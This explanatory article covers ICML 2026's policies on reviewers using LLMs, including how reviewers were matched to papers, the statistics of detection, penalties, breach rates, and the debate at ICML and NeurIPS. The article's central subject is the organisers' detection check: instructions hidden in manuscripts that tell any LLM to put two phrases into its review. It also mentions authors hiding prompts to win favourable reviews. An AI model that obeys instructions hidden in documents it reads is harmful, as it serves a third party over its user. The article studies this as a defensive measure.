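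The organisers also asked in both surveys what people would use LLMs for. Polishing their own text was by far the most popular use, with about 70% saying they were likely or very likely to do it. About 40% said they would be hampered without such help and might stop reviewing. The organisers therefore allowed polishing under Policy B, although they knew this would rule out some detection tools.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked reviewers who preferred Policy B how they would behave under Policy A. The answers suggested that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant". The researchers warned against relying on this, because the question was hypothetical and people who answer surveys may be more likely to follow rules.

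### What each policy allowed

| Use of an LLM | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts or passages in the paper | No | Yes |
| Finding related work | No | Yes |
| Polishing a finished review | No | Yes |
| Summarising the paper | No | No |
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | No | No |
| Suggesting questions for the authors | No | No |
| Outlining or writing the review | No | No |

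Policy A made an exception for search engines and spelling checkers that contain an LLM. Under Policy B, reviewers could give a manuscript only to "privacy-compliant" tools, whose providers do not train on the text and limit how long they keep it. Enterprise versions, personal subscriptions with training switched off and self-hosted models qualified. The organisers admitted they could not realistically enforce this condition.

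Summarising was the next most popular use in the surveys after the three that Policy B allows, but the organisers excluded it because they wanted reviewers to assess papers themselves. Asking an LLM to explain a paper can come close to asking for a summary. ICML's suggested workflow separates the two by having reviewers read the paper with an LLM's help, then write the summary, criticisms and verdict without it. They return to the LLM only to polish the result.

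### Matching papers with reviewers

Authors either required Policy A for their paper or allowed Policy B. Reviewers could choose A, choose B or accept either, and ICML then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers that required Policy A went only to reviewers under that policy, while the others could go to reviewers under either. Reviewers did not know what the authors had chosen, and authors did not know which policy their reviewers were following.

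ICML needed enough reviewers for the papers that required Policy A, so it ruled that anyone who co-authored one must be willing to review under the same policy.

Authors were more relaxed about AI use in reviewing than the survey had suggested. Kim and colleagues report that authors allowed Policy B for 16,877 main-track papers, roughly 70% of all submissions. Even so, 63% of reviewers worked under Policy A, partly because 8,387 people had said they would accept either policy. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), nobody who strongly preferred Policy B ended up under Policy A. Some reviewers may have accepted Policy A's ban only because a co-author required it for a joint paper. They are unlikely to have forgotten the ban, because the reviewing website displayed a reminder on every paper.

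### How the check worked

ICML enforced Policy A with hidden instructions rather than text detectors. The organisers added text to each manuscript that a person would not normally see, instructing any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. If both phrases appeared, somebody had almost certainly given the manuscript to an LLM and used its output.

For each paper, the organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The first could be any of the 170,000 and the second any of the remaining 169,999. The order does not matter, so the number of possible pairs is

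170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14,449,915,000

or about 14 billion. A reviewer might use several phrases from the list by accident, which gives more than one chance of a match. Suppose that a review contains eight of them. Those eight form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so the chance that one is the pair drawn for that paper is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 516 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A were like this, the chance of even one accidental match among them would be about 1 in 10,000.

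The eight phrases are only an illustration, but the organisers also put the probability of making at least one false accusation in the whole batch at 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*. Keeping it low is a much stricter standard than keeping the error rate low for each review. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 human-written reviews would wrongly flag about 53 in a batch of 53,000.

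ICML based its check on a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains why the phrases must be random. Text detectors look at style, so they may repeatedly flag someone who naturally writes like an LLM. Drawing phrases at random lets the organisers limit the risk of false accusations without assuming anything about how people write. Rao and colleagues tested the method on more than ten thousand reviews and found no false positives.

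The calculation covers only coincidences. A reviewer who noticed the instruction might also mention it in the review, so a person checked every flagged case.

### The penalties

The organisers announced the results on 18 March 2026. They had flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, and deleted all of those reviews. According to the check, 51 of the reviewers had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted the rest of their reviews too.

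ICML also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It required every paper to have one author nominated as a "reciprocal reviewer", and rejected the paper if that person had written a flagged review. The rejected papers belonged to 398 such reviewers. The other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. The organisers first said that all 506 were reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March.

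*AI's latest casualty* (2026) treats the case as evidence that LLMs let reviewers outsource their judgment without being accountable for it. That may be true of the 51, but the check cannot show who formed the opinions in a review. The organisers say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The other 455 reviewers, nine in ten of those caught, had half or fewer of their reviews flagged. ICML reviewers wrote about five reviews each on average, and in the organisers' tests most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in an LLM's answer for all five papers would therefore usually have had at least three reviews flagged. Many of the 455 probably used an LLM in this way for only some of their papers.

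### Why the 1% is a minimum

The organisers describe the 795 flagged reviews as about 1% of all reviews. But all 795 were under Policy A, and the total includes some 34,000 reviews under Policy B. The flagged reviews make up 1.5% of those under Policy A. About 11,300 of ICML's 17,886 reviewers worked under Policy A, and 506 of them, or 4.5%, were caught. This share is higher than the share of reviews because most of those caught had only one or two flagged reviews.

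The real rate of LLM use was higher still. Models sometimes failed to follow the instruction, although correcting for an 80% success rate would raise 1.5% only to 1.9%. More importantly, the check detects only breaches in which an LLM reads the manuscript and its output ends up in the review. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and then wrote the report alone also broke Policy A, but the check would not flag that review. The check can also be circumvented, and it was publicly known for almost the whole review period. The organisers think it may have caught only some of the most careless cases.

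Kim and colleagues' survey, which left out the reviewers already caught, allows a rough estimate of how many breaches the check missed. Among respondents under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. If the respondents were typical of the uncaught reviewers under that policy, about 26% of all Policy A reviewers broke the rule (the 4.5% caught, plus 22.5% of the remaining 95.5%). The check would then have caught about one in six rule-breakers, or fewer if some respondents hid their use.

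Reviewers who had asked for the ban followed it better than those who had merely accepted it. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed 59% of the first group's reviews as human-written, compared with 47% of the second group's. If Pangram is right, people who had chosen to work without LLMs still used them in about four in ten reviews.

The hidden phrases also appeared in 2.9% of reviews under Policy B, nearly twice the rate under Policy A. The organisers took no action on these reviews because Policy B allowed reviewers to give manuscripts to an LLM.

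### Breaches of Policy B

Policy B allowed much of the help reviewers had asked for, but 36.5% of respondents under it reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not mention using an LLM to expand notes into full text, which 23% had done.

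Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses of LLMs under either policy often blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about the limits. One said they might sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which Policy B was meant to prevent. ICML had no good way to detect this, because even if the hidden phrases appeared in a review, they could not show whether the LLM had polished the criticism or invented it.

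### The dispute over hidden instructions

ICML forbids authors from hiding instructions to LLMs in their papers. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML can reject all of an author's submissions for doing so, even if some co-authors did not know about the instructions. The organisers' own check therefore looks like a double standard.

ICML had answered this objection in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). ICML said that authors who hide a prompt to get a favourable review are committing misconduct, much as if they had tried to bribe the reviewer, but that a prompt that only detects LLM use is acceptable. The distinction is reasonable because the organisers ask for two phrases in their instruction and do not favour any paper.

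*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, goes further and suggests that a hidden watermark might be the most ethical defence against LLM reviews. It includes an interview with an author who had hidden a self-serving prompt. Asked why they had not simply told the LLM to refuse, the author replied that this would have been less risky, but that a reviewer who noticed the prompt could easily get around it.

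The argument intensified when NeurIPS added hidden instructions to its own papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objects to "treating your reviewers as suspects" and thinks a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, replies that researchers showed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text. Shah is defending his own project, but several respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey also praised the check, though some of them added that it was "already obsolete".

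Both sides appeal to trust. Auer is concerned about reviewers' trust in the organisers, but ICML's organisers also had to consider authors who had required Policy A and expected reviewers to follow it. Never checking for breaches would have protected the reviewers' trust but undermined that of the authors.

Hidden instructions can also harm innocent authors. Auer found one in the first of eight NeurIPS papers he was reviewing, assumed the authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding another in a second paper, but worries that other reviewers may have made the same mistake. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it was writing to every reviewer who noticed the prompts to ask them not to penalise the papers. This helps only if reviewers report the prompts to the committee.

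Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing, calls the method a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the system. The ICML respondents who blamed their workload would probably agree, and they recommended giving each reviewer fewer papers and matching them better to the reviewer's expertise.

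### Rejecting a paper for its reviewer's breach

ICML's penalty also affected people who had done nothing wrong. A rejected paper might be excellent, and its co-authors might not have known how their colleague was reviewing. ICML accepted about 26.5% of the papers in the larger group of Kim and colleagues' trial. If the 497 rejected papers were of average quality, ICML would have accepted about 130 of them without the penalty.

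When submissions opened, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues argued in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors receive a service from their peers and owe one in return, which is why each paper must nominate a reviewer. They warned that a reviewer who failed in this duty could have all their papers rejected. For other abuses, such as collusion, they said they might reject every paper by a research group's leader, even if the leader had not known about them.

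By that standard, ICML was fairly lenient. It rejected only papers for which the person caught was the nominated reviewer, not every paper that person had co-authored. Conferences also have few other ways to penalise unpaid reviewers. But a paper was rejected whether its nominated reviewer had one flagged review or five, and most people who broke the rule probably went unpenalised because the check missed them.

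Respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey were divided about enforcement. Some thought a complete ban was the only defensible rule, because any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted broad permission, because they thought rules that nobody can enforce mainly "punish honest reviewers". Many proposed judging the review rather than how it was written, and penalizing poor or obviously LLM-generated reports. Suggested penalties included rejecting the reviewer's own papers, as ICML had done.

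### What other conferences did

NeurIPS adopted the hidden instructions after Shah shared the method with its organisers, but it did not copy the two-policy system. Its reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload papers to them.

NeurIPS is also testing a suggestion from many ICML respondents, that the conference provide an LLM and record how reviewers use it. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, volunteers review without an LLM, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. The conference logs every prompt and answer, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. From the logs, organisers can see whether a reviewer asked the LLM for a verdict, which ICML could not do under Policy B. But volunteers who know that the conference is recording them may behave more carefully than other reviewers, and nothing stops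 them from also using another chatbot.

ICLR relies on disclosure instead. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit part of a review to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. Organisers can then compare the reviewer's own opinion with the finished text, but only if the reviewer admits to using an LLM. The policy also suggests that reviewers consider submitting only their original assessment, without using an LLM.
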